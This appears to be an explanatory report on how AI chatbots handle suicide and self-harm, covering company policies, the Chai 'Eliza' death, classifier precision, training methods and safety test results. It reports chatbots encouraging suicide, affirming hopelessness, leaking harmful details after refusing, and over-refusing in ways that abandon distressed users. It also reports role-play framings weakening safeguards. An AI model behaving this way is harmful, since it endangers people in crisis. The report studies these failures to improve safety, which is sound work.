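| Anthropic (Claude) | Automated audits to reduce agreement with hopeless thoughts | Classifier that triggers a crisis banner; adults only |
| DeepSeek | No published policy on self-harm | No published safety framework |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects high-risk requests to crisis resources without continuing | Filters for dangerous content; parental controls |
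| Meta (Llama) | Classifier that deployers can use to block replies | Blocking and banners left to each deployer |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathy, grounding exercises and referral to professional care | Access to crisis lines; protections for teenagers |
| xAI (Grok) | Bans promotion of harm to the user | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent; a children's mode |

These entries describe what companies had published, which may differ from what their chatbots do. Google's stated approach was to redirect without continuing, but in the primer's examples from that month, Gemini answered a question about self-injury with coping techniques as well as helplines.

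Meta and OpenAI have since added protections for teenagers. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with its own chatbot, Meta AI. ABC News (2026) adds, in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk*, that the package included emergency response features. These protections don't cover people who use a companion that another company has built on Llama. Meta deploys Meta AI but only develops Llama, so an assessment of one is little evidence about the other.

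OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes it as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts it takes to belong to users aged 13 to 17. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis referral, and after the launch ChatGPT failed to give one for more than a quarter of those prompts. The nonprofit rated it an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Because the two rounds took place weeks apart, a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences between them. The missed referrals are still evidence that adding protective features to a chatbot does not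 guarantee that its model will reply safely.

Anthropic's protocol describes systems that detect people in distress, people seeking advice about someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide. The banner can therefore reach a user who presents a real fear as a story, but it will also appear to some novelists.

### The notice on Chai

The response to the Belgian death in 2023 is an early example of a company addressing a dangerous model with a notice on the screen. The man, whom the press called Pierre, was in his thirties and had young children. He had become intensely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from his family. For six weeks he confided in Eliza, the default character on the companion app Chai.

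Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) draws on chat logs that the widow of a man who died by suicide gave to the newspaper La Libre. The chatbot, Eliza, told him that his wife and children were dead and professed love and jealousy. He began asking whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself, and according to his widow and the logs, the chatbot encouraged him to die. His widow believes he would be alive without those conversations. He also had a history of psychological difficulties.

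Chai started from GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further using human feedback. Chai co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because Chai itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging." Chai also controlled the app, and EleutherAI had no way to show users a warning or intervene in a conversation.

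Reporters at another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, tested the app before Chai changed it by creating a character and posing as a depressed person. According to *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, a reader's translation of their article, the character tried a few times to cheer them up and later encouraged suicide. The app showed no warning or referral, but it did filter sexual content unless users turned the filter off. Chai could therefore already screen conversations, but had not done so to protect people who mentioned suicide.

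After the death, co-founder William Beauchamp said that Chai would now place helpful text beneath anything potentially unsafe, as Twitter and Instagram did. The comparison overlooks that social networks usually attach such notices to what people have written, while Chai attached them to its own model's output, which it could have withheld.

Vice then tried the app and found that the chatbot still gave very harmful content, including information about methods, when a reporter explicitly asked for help to die. Vice did not report whether the notice appeared beneath those replies. The user would have received the dangerous information either way, and if the notice was missing, detection had failed too. This informal test does not establish a failure rate, but a later one had a similar result. In September 2024 Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, wrote in the magazine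 L'Espresso that a companion he had created on Chai encouraged him when he expressed suicidal intent.

Chai told the regulator, eSafety, that by mid-2025 a different model took over when a classifier flagged a message about self-harm, and replied with resources and de-escalation. This is a better design than a notice because it replaces the original reply instead of adding to it. Yet eSafety also reported that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm. eSafety did not reconcile the two statements or test the app, so the public cannot tell which is right.

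The regulator also found that Chai had no tools checking users' messages on 22% of the models in its service. An outside partner that hosted one of Chai's own models checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

### When protections fail together

Two imperfect protections are usually better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail in the same conversations. Suppose a service has 10,000 high-risk conversations and its model responds harmfully in 5% of them, or 500. A separate classifier misses 20% of the 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the classifier also misses 20% of the 500, so both protections fail in 100 conversations, or 1% of the total.

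Now suppose that the classifier misses 60% of the conversations in which the model errs. The number rises to 300, or 3%. The classifier's overall record can look exactly the same as before: it still misses 2,000 conversations, but 300 of these are now among the 500 bad ones and 1,700 among the other 9,500. A company could truthfully report 80% recall in both situations and have three times as many unprotected users in the second. The figures are invented, but the rule is general:

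*Rate of joint failure = rate of model errors × share of those errors that the classifier misses*

The two separate error rates in this example cannot settle the answer. They are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that detecting a risk protects the user. Detecting a harmful reply protects the user only if the service then blocks or replaces it. If the classifier only triggers a banner, all 500 people still read the harmful reply.

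The model and the classifier are likely to fail in some of the same conversations because they process much the same text. Indirect wording, a fictional setting or a danger that builds up slowly can mislead both. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety training can weaken in long chats and that its classifier has let harmful content through by underestimating how severe it was. A long conversation with few explicit statements could expose both weaknesses at once. The risk is greater if a company builds the classifier from the same model or trains it on the same examples.

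A more avoidable problem arises when several protections depend on one signal. Suppose a service has a banner, a human review team and an alert to a relative. If each had its own detector, and each detector independently missed 20% of cases, all three protections would fail together in only 0.8% of cases. If a single classifier with the same miss rate triggered all three, they would fail together in 20% of cases. Having that classifier trigger a fourth protection would not help any of the people it missed.

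The protections in ChatGPT for Teens also share a trigger, which is the system's estimate of the user's age. Common Sense Media's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in conversation, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days of testing. A child whom the system mistakes for an adult therefore gets none of the teenage version's special settings.

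The same assessment suggests that a family cannot rely on one protection to work when another fails. Besides missing referrals, the service sent parents no alerts about more than a dozen new, linked teenage accounts, even after explicit disclosures. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. The referral and alert results came from different conversations, so they do not show how often both protections fail for the same teenager.

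Designers can reduce this overlap by giving protections different triggers. Character.AI told eSafety that its version for under-18s checked users' messages against a list of terms and ran a separate classifier over the model's replies. The list will miss unusual wording, but the classifier may catch the harmful answer that follows. A help button that is always on the screen needs no detection. Anthropic has a procedure for handling concerns from users or third parties, so a worried friend can report a problem that the automated system has not detected.

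The most useful measurement is the classifier's miss rate in conversations where the model has already responded badly. Testers can collect these failures before release and run the classifier on them. Companies may not yet have even overall error rates. When eSafety asked the four companion services how often their detection tools were wrong, Chub AI had no figures and Nomi no longer recorded the figures it once had. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall but did not supply an error rate.

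### Dividing the work

How much a developer can do after release depends on how it supplies the model. If deployers use an API, every message passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can run its own classifier, correct the model and cut off a deployer that ignores its rules. It can do none of this for copies of the model that people have downloaded, so it has to do most of its work on those before release, by training and testing the model and clearly documenting what it does badly.

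The deployer controls the interface and knows things that the developer usually does not, such as the persona, the intended audience, the user's country and whether a parent has linked an account. But a deployer may have few people to work on safety. Nomi told eSafety that none of its seven staff were dedicated to safety, while Character.AI had 37 people working on it. A small company that cannot test all the models it offers should probably offer fewer, and choose ones whose developers publish evidence about them.

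If either company could do a task, their contract should name the one that will. Otherwise each may assume the other is checking the replies. The table divides the main tasks by which company can do them. A company that is both developer and deployer has to do them all.

| Task | Who can perform it | How to check that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to withhold means, discourage self-harm and point to human help | Developer; also a deployer that fine-tunes | Run clinician-written conversations on the model without its interface, and repeat after any further training |
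| Keep personas from overriding that training | Both: the developer trains for it, the deployer writes or approves the personas | Repeat the same conversations with the real system prompts, including a sample of characters made by users |
| Check messages and replies for risk | Both, if the developer hosts the model; otherwise the deployer, perhaps with the developer's classifier | Send test cases through every model in the service, and measure the miss rate where the model erred |
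| Block or replace a harmful reply | Whoever runs the check on replies | Insert known harmful replies in a closed test system and confirm that none reaches the screen |
| Show crisis help that works | Deployer | Try it in text and voice, on each type of device and in each country served |
| Track time and repeated warning signs across conversations | Deployer | Run test accounts for several weeks and inspect what the service recorded and did |
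| Apply protections for minors | Deployer | Register test accounts with a false adult age, then disclose a younger one |
| Alert a parent or other contact | Deployer | Link test accounts, simulate a disclosure and time the alert |
| Describe the service's powers truthfully | Both: the deployer supplies the facts, the developer trains the model to follow them | Ask repeatedly whether anyone will be told, and compare the answers with actual practice |
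| Act on reports from users and third parties | Both | Submit a test report to each company and follow it until someone decides what to do |
| Retest after a change of model | Both: the developer gives notice, the deployer tests the product | Compare the dates of model changes with the dates of completed tests |

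## Training the model to respond safely

A deployer can add a banner or block a bad reply, but the model writes most of what a user in distress reads. A developer can improve those replies by training the model or changing its system prompt. Only training carries over into products that other companies build on the model.

### From a written policy to a trained model

Training starts with a written guide that describes good and bad replies. OpenAI calls these guides taxonomies and uses them to train and score its models. Nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries advise the company. More than 170 of them contributed in the months before its October 2025 report by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, or giving general guidance.

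A dangerous reply can sound supportive, so the policy must do more than tell the model to "be supportive". It has to settle specific questions, such as whether the model may agree that self-injury brings relief. Many people who injure themselves say it does, and a sympathetic listener might agree. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's reviewers called such agreement undesirable even in a reply that goes on to discourage self-harm. They counted it as progress that the model less often suggested replacing self-injury with milder physical discomfort. Clinicians dispute the value of these substitutes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm.

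Next the developer needs conversations to train and test on. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimates, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about five. Developers therefore use classifiers to find relevant conversations, use ones that people have chosen to share, or simulate them. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Simulation protects real people's privacy, but a simulated user may express distress more clearly than a real one, so a model that does well in simulations may still miss it when people mention dying in a flat or joking way.

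The two main ways to train on this material are to have the model imitate ideal replies and to score each of several replies it writes. *Reinforcement learning* then makes the model more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. Anthropic bases its scores on people's preferences and on material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Expert advice matters because a clinician would mark down the agreeable replies that tend to score well in ordinary preference ratings.

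The developer then grades the model on conversations that were not in its training data, studies the failures, revises the policy or the examples, and trains again. This has to continue after release because each new model is trained separately and can lose good behaviour its predecessor had. Anthropic reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt in its own app. A system prompt is quick to change, but the fault remains for any company that uses the model with a different prompt.

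### Safe completion

Earlier safety training mostly taught models to choose between answering a request and refusing it. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called *safe completion* with GPT-5. It trains the model to help as much as it can within safety limits, for example by giving a partial or general answer when the details would be dangerous.

When a novelist is writing about a character's suicide, a model trained for safe completion can help with the family's grief and the missed chances to intervene without describing how the character died. If someone who has just injured themselves asks whether they need a doctor, a refusal could be dangerous. A safe reply tells them to get medical help now, gives the emergency number and leaves out anything that could help them do more damage. The model cannot be sure who is asking or why, but safe completion makes a wrong guess less harmful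 because the reply omits the dangerous detail either way.

The main weakness of partial answers is that they can still give too much detail. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt on questions about illegal drugs, the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic deliberately graded them strictly. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 gave overly long and detailed replies in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a dangerous activity less dangerous.

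A grader that only checks whether a reply opens with a refusal would pass a reply that refuses and then gives harmful information. For self-harm, the grader should assess the full reply by what a person at risk could do with the information. It should also apply this check to the whole conversation, because a user can gather over several replies what the model would not give in one.

### The parts of a good reply

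Suppose an adult in the United States has been telling a chatbot about losing a job, then writes, "My sister would be better off not having to worry about me."

A poor reply might be: "After everything she's done for you, it makes sense that you feel like a burden. You don't have to explain yourself to anyone else. I'm always here." The reply is warm and contains no information about self-harm. But it accepts the belief that the sister would be better off, discourages the user from talking to other people and offers the chatbot in their place. It also ignores the possibility that the user is thinking about suicide.

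A better reply might be: "I'm worried about you. When you say she'd be better off, do you mean you're thinking about ending your life? Losing your job has clearly hurt, but feeling like a burden doesn't mean you are one. Please talk to a trained counsellor tonight. You can call or text 988 at any hour, and if you think you might act on these thoughts, call 911 now. Could you tell your sister how bad things have got? If you don't know how to start, we can work out the first sentence together."

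The reply asks directly about suicidal thoughts because the user's words could express exhaustion, a passive wish to be dead or a plan, and the right help depends on which it is. Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask this directly and to distinguish suicidal thoughts from urges to self-injure, which Anthropic's reviewers counted as an improvement. The reply also expresses concern and gently disagrees with the user's belief that they are a burden. It encourages them to seek help and gives a specific service that is available where they live.

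The final offer invites the user to keep talking, with the aim of involving the sister. According to Anthropic's protocol on self-harm, the model should remain supportive after a referral because reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and making them feel heard are all critical to stabilising a crisis. But a promise to be available at any time would present the chatbot as a substitute for other people.

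The model also has to describe outside help fairly. If a user says that a past helpline call went badly, the model should acknowledge the experience without implying that the next call will go the same way. Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. It avoided the opposite mistake of promising that a call would never lead to contact with emergency services.

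Not every reply needs all of these parts. If the user says they are about to act, the emergency number should come first and the discussion of the lost job can wait. If they say they already have a therapist, contacting that person may be the best next step. A model that repeats the same referral after every message soon sounds automatic.

### What the companies' own tests found

In October 2025 OpenAI reported how an updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, handled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader scored the model 91% compliant with the company's policy, up from 77% for the August version. In a separate comparison (n=630), clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used.

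The first result means that non-compliance in hard cases fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The second result is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 40% to about 19% or from 4% to about 2%.

OpenAI also reported that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree on 68% of them. A high automated score therefore shows that a model follows one company's policy, which many competent clinicians might have written differently. Developers could set strict rules where clinicians agree, such as never helping someone hide an injury, and allow more variation in tone and in how soon the model suggests a helpline.

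Another limitation is that a reply passes OpenAI's main safety benchmark if it contains nothing that the company's policy forbids, so a cold reply that gives only a phone number could pass. OpenAI reported that the October update raised GPT-5's score from 0.874 to 0.933 for conversations that showed an intent to self-harm. But in the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave the August and October versions the same score, 0.893. The company had warned that the tests might change. In the later measurement, the score for requests for self-harm instructions did rise clearly, from 0.858 to 0.943. A difference of a few points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

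OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests closer to the hardest real cases, in which usually only the conversation as a whole reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence. OpenAI tested the model alone and then with safety information from the user's other conversations, and reported significant gains on every test set. It also found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

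Anthropic published separate figures on self-harm that month for single messages, whole conversations and harmless requests. Each cell below gives the figure for the model without a system prompt, then the figure with the system prompt used in Anthropic's app.

| Model | Risky single messages answered safely | Whole conversations handled appropriately | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
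| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% / 100% | 60% / 94% | 0% / 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% / 100% | 69% / 90% | 0.09% / 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% / 99.82% | 63% / 90% | 0.15% / 0.45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% / 99.91% | 58% / 100% | 0% / 0.43% |

The system prompt made a large difference in longer conversations, but it also led the model to refuse about one harmless request in 220. A company that builds a companion chatbot on Fable 5.1 and writes its own prompt should therefore expect a result closer to 60% than 94% until its own tests show otherwise. Anthropic advises such companies to add comparable safeguards. The results in the table are too imprecise to rank the models, because the margin of error on Fable 5.1's 60% is 14 percentage points either way.

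It is also unclear whether the models are improving. Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, also without a system prompt. The newer models' scores are lower, but Anthropic regularly revises its tests, so the newer tests may be harder. Some of the fall could be real, since the company acknowledged regressions in Fable 5. Running the older models on the current test would help to settle the question.

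### Why long conversations are harder

Part of the gap between single messages and whole conversations is arithmetic. In Anthropic's multi-turn test, the model has to behave appropriately throughout. If each of ten replies independently had a 95% chance of being appropriate, all ten would be appropriate only about 60% of the time:

*0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60*

A low multi-turn score therefore does not prove that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. To find out, testers would have to compare its error rate early and late in the same conversations, on messages of similar difficulty.

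Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

One likely reason is that the model's input includes its own earlier replies, and it tends to stay consistent with them. If it has already agreed that a situation is hopeless, it is more likely to agree again. As the conversation grows, the system prompt and the user's first disclosure also make up a smaller share of the text, and the deployer's software may drop the oldest messages when the text exceeds the model's limit. Training examples may also be much shorter than the conversations people have over weeks.

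Anthropic tested whether its models could recover when earlier replies in a conversation had been poor. It used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through a feedback button, and which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Newer models continued these conversations as if they had written the earlier replies. The share of appropriate responses rose from 36% for Opus 4.1 to 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to recover from a bad start, though Sonnet 4.5 still failed in more than a quarter of cases.

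In response to its own finding, OpenAI built a set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios, in which failure was especially likely. By October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. It has since added safety summaries, which give the model relevant warning signs from a user's other chats.

In September 2026, Anthropic's reviewers looked at several kinds of harmful request and found that Fable 5.1 still sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These lapses were not pervasive, and the app's system prompt reduced them. Deployers can look for them by starting some tests from the middle of a long, troubled conversation. They can also try repeating the key safety instructions as a chat gets longer, and measure whether that helps.

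### Agreement with hopelessness and over-refusal

A model may agree with a user's hopelessness if it is overly supportive, or refuse to discuss it if it is overly cautious. Training that reduces one of these errors can increase the other.

Anthropic saw a similar trade-off when it tested models on a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but testing showed that users sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus. The low scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Still, Opus 4.5 recovered far better in conversations about suicide and self-harm than in this test. A model that has learned to handle explicit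 danger may still agree too readily when a user expresses despair as a complaint about work or family.

Clinicians accept a patient's feelings while questioning dangerous beliefs. Graders should therefore score warmth and agreement separately, so that a kind reply does not earn credit for endorsing one.

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that when a chatbot over-refuses by suddenly breaking off an emotional conversation, the user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help. Their main example is an anonymous user of the social network RedNote who had felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed and isolated. Therapists regard ending treatment suddenly as a form of abandonment, and a clinician who has to restrict a patient in a crisis tries to preserve the relationship.

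Ni and Yang propose replacing abrupt refusals with gradual ones. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arises. When it detected risk, it would slow the conversation down, acknowledge the feeling, explain the relevant rule in plain language and offer two to four safe choices, such as calling a helpline or drafting a message to a friend. It would then help the user plan the next step. Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on users.

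Offering choices and explaining a limit without blame are sensible ideas, but the full sequence is too slow for somebody in immediate danger. One suggested line asks how the user feels about hearing that safety rules may limit the topic, which draws attention away from the danger. Another tells the user that they and the chatbot can keep building on their progress when the user comes back, which could deepen reliance on the chatbot. In an emergency, the model needs only one sentence about what it cannot help with before it directs the user to human help.

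The near-zero refusal rates in Anthropic's table come from clearly harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. A model could answer all of these and still do this kind of harm by answering a desperate message with a stock sentence. To detect that, testers need to score whether the model stays engaged in conversations with people in distress. Anthropic's multi-turn tests partly do this by checking whether the model offers resources without being overbearing and avoids over-refusing.

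### Whether a companion should drop its role

The same tension arises when a user tells a companion character that they want to die. Nomi's chief executive defended staying in character, and an abrupt change of voice could feel like the rejection that Ni and Yang describe. But staying in character can also be dangerous. A character told Megan Garcia's son to come home to it after he had expressed suicidal thoughts.

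A companion chatbot can keep its name and gentle manner while dropping the fiction. It should say that it is an AI and cannot come to the user. It should also say that it cannot call anyone, unless the service can alert someone. It should then ask directly about suicidal thoughts and help the user reach a person. It should stop the romance, the shared imaginary world and any suggestion that the character would suffer without the user, because each can give the user a reason to die or to keep the conversation secret. No trial has compared this approach with staying fully in character or with switching to a neutral voice, so the case for it is based on clinical reasoning and known failures.

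When the model cannot tell whether a user is speaking for a character or for themselves, it can step outside the story for a sentence and ask. This will annoy some people who are only role-playing, but treating a real disclosure as part of the story could do far more harm.

Romantic role-play is especially dangerous, and a developer can train a model to avoid it with younger users. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in it with anyone known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

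Developers also need to train the model on crisis conversations in which it plays a persona. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, and noted a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. A model trained to handle crisis conversations only as a helpful assistant may not respond the same way when a system prompt tells it to play the user's girlfriend.

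## Detecting risk as a conversation unfolds

The model writes the reply, but another part of the service usually has to decide whether to show a banner, bring in a reviewer or alert a relative. Most large services base that decision on a classifier, which has to find a few worrying messages among many harmless ones. The signs of danger may also be spread over an hour of conversation.

### Scores and thresholds

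A classifier gives each piece of text a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated risk. The deployer chooses a threshold, and the software acts on any score above it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false flags. Unless the developer has checked the scores against known cases, a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that seven in ten such messages indicate real risk.

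The simplest classifiers score each message separately, while others also read the messages before it. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the second kind, built at the digital health company Sword Health. It uses the conversation so far to label each user message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, accounts of past trauma and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work." The classifier was trained on simulated conversations that another language model had labelled after reading them to the end. In live use, though, it has to judge each message without knowing what the user will write next.

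Recognizing that a conversation is risky is easier than identifying when it became risky. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a later Sword Health system on simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the individual risky messages. Part of the gap reflects disagreement among the psychologists about timing. When more than one considered a conversation risky, they picked the same starting point only 61.3% of the time. Even so, in 20.8% of the risky conversations, the system raised its first flag at least two turns after the psychologists did, and a chatbot can give a dangerous answer in that time.

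A service can also count warning signs across an account's history. Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager makes "a few searches within a short period of time" for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains that sending too many unnecessary alerts would make the alerts less useful. A similar rule could have detected the rise in Adam Raine's flags.

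### How earlier messages change a question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How do I put my dog's registration in someone else's name?" A classifier that reads only this message might give it a risk score of 0.02, since it looks like a question about paperwork.

Suppose the user wrote twenty minutes earlier, "I can't keep doing this," and then, when the chatbot mentioned the summer, "I don't think I'll be here by then." Giving away a loved pet can be part of putting one's affairs in order before a suicide attempt. A classifier that reads all three messages might score the same question about the pet at 0.75, and the software would act if its threshold were 0.5. A list of alarming keywords would have missed all three messages, because none mentions death or self-harm.

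Context can also lower a risk score. If the user had just accepted a job abroad, "I won't be here by then" would refer to the move. The model does not need to refuse the question in either case, but in the worrying one it should ask about suicide before answering.

Systems can also mistake a safe conversation for an emergency. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a model that was helping a patient recount a past event as part of therapy. The model responded as if the event were happening now, telling the patient to leave the scene and contact the authorities. One judge called this a "catastrophic misreading of the therapeutic context."

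### Why most flags are false

At OpenAI's estimate of 0.05%, 500 in every million ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500. It raises 450 true flags and 9,995 false ones:

*Precision = true flags ÷ all flags = 450 ÷ 10,445 ≈ 4%*

A classifier that correctly clears 99% of harmless messages is therefore wrong in about 96% of the cases it flags. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 90% of these false alarms.

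| Per million messages | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 450 | 450 |
| True cases missed | 50 | 50 |
| False flags | 9,995 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | About 4% | About 31% |
| Flags for each true case caught | 23 | 3 |

Published classifiers have not reached a false positive rate of 0.1% on mental health conversations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of risky messages, the two MindGuard models wrongly flagged 3.1% and 4.1% of safe messages, and four general-purpose classifiers wrongly flagged between 6.6% and 82%. In that test 3.7% of messages were risky, so about half of the better MindGuard model's flags would have been correct. If only 0.05% of messages were risky, as on ChatGPT, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.4%. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because most ChatGPT messages are about things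 like recipes and code, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than a conversation with a therapist. Even so, a deployer should not assume that precision measured on a therapy app will hold for a general assistant.

One way to reduce false positives is to check each flag again. In the Sword Health system, a small classifier screens everything, and a slower model then reasons about whether the flagged text involves exaggeration, metaphor or events long past. On a public set of single messages, Areias and colleagues found that the extra check cut the false-positive rate from 10% to 1.6%, while recall fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. The slower model costs more to run, but it processes only a small share of the traffic.

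False flags also accumulate over time. If someone sends 50 harmless messages a week and each has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, that person has about a 5% chance of at least one flag in any given week. Waiting for three flags in a week would reduce this to about two in 100,000 if the errors were independent, but often they are not. A crime novelist or a nurse may set off the same classifier every working day, so this rule filters out random errors much better than repeated ones. It is also slow to respond and may miss someone who discloses a plan only once.

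### Matching the action to the precision

A precision of about 4% can be acceptable for a crisis banner. At that level, 22 people see the banner unnecessarily for every one who needs it, but most of them lose only a moment. Anthropic accepts this trade-off when its classifier shows the banner for fictional scenarios centred on suicide. The harm is greater if the banner appears so often that regular users stop reading it.

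Switching to a safer model, or giving the current one extra guidance, does little harm after a false alarm if the new replies remain useful to someone who was never at risk. Areias and colleagues tested software that gave the model a clinical protocol to follow in its reply when two checks both confirmed a risk. Based on psychologists' ratings, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The study did not measure how false flags affected safe conversations, which a deployer would need to know before setting a low threshold.

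Human review needs better precision because reviewers' time is limited and each false flag exposes a private conversation to a stranger. At three minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from a million messages would take about 520 hours with the classifier that has a 1% false-positive rate and about 73 hours with the one that has a 0.1% rate. The longer queue would also delay help for users who are actually at risk.

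An alert to a relative needs the highest precision. Even at 31%, about two out of three alerts would frighten a family without good reason. Some schools in the United States use Gaggle, software that monitors what students write and store in their school accounts. According to an Associated Press analysis reported by Fortune (2025), Gaggle sent one Kansas district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 of the alerts came from homework. The alerts covered other concerns besides self-harm, but a chatbot that helps with essays could raise false alarms in the same way.

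OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) both describe human review before any alert is sent. Meta still alerts the parent when the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms.

A deployer can set several thresholds on one risk score, for example showing a banner at 0.3, switching to a safer model at 0.5 and alerting a reviewer at 0.9. If a message from someone at risk is mistakenly scored 0.1, it still triggers none of these safeguards. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, uses three levels: no action, crisis resources while the conversation continues, and a fixed message that blocks the exchange.

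A classifier that checks the chatbot's replies can catch some of these cases. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* introduces a free one, developed with the Canadian research institute Mila, that screens for encouragement of suicide and instructions for it. Its precision and recall were nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but recall fell to about 89% on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases. It checks one reply at a time, so it would probably not flag a helpful answer about the dog's registration.

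The automated judge in *TherapyGym* (2026) flagged 21 of the 26 replies that experts had marked as unsafe for risk of self-harm or harm to others, but also 31 acceptable ones. This trade-off, which favours catching unsafe replies over avoiding false alarms, suits a tool that selects replies for experts to study. If a live service had blocked every flagged reply, more than half of the blocked replies would have been acceptable, and some people in distress would have received a stock message unnecessarily.

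### The Ash audit

Most of these figures come from simulated conversations or test sets. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), published in January, is an audit of real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The audit drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which also helped fund a fifth author's research.

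Ash has two protections against self-harm. Its model is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, and a separate live classifier can trigger a banner whatever the model writes. To find out what the classifier had missed, the researchers used another language model to check every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that this language model had flagged and the classifier had not.

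| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No risk found | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Risk confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers raised the threshold for sending a conversation to the psychologists between September and December, so the fall from 576 to 224 does not mean that fewer people were in distress. In September, one flag in four runs was enough. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could handle, so in December the researchers required at least three. Of the September flags, 318 would not have met the stricter standard, and none of those was a case in which both protections had failed.

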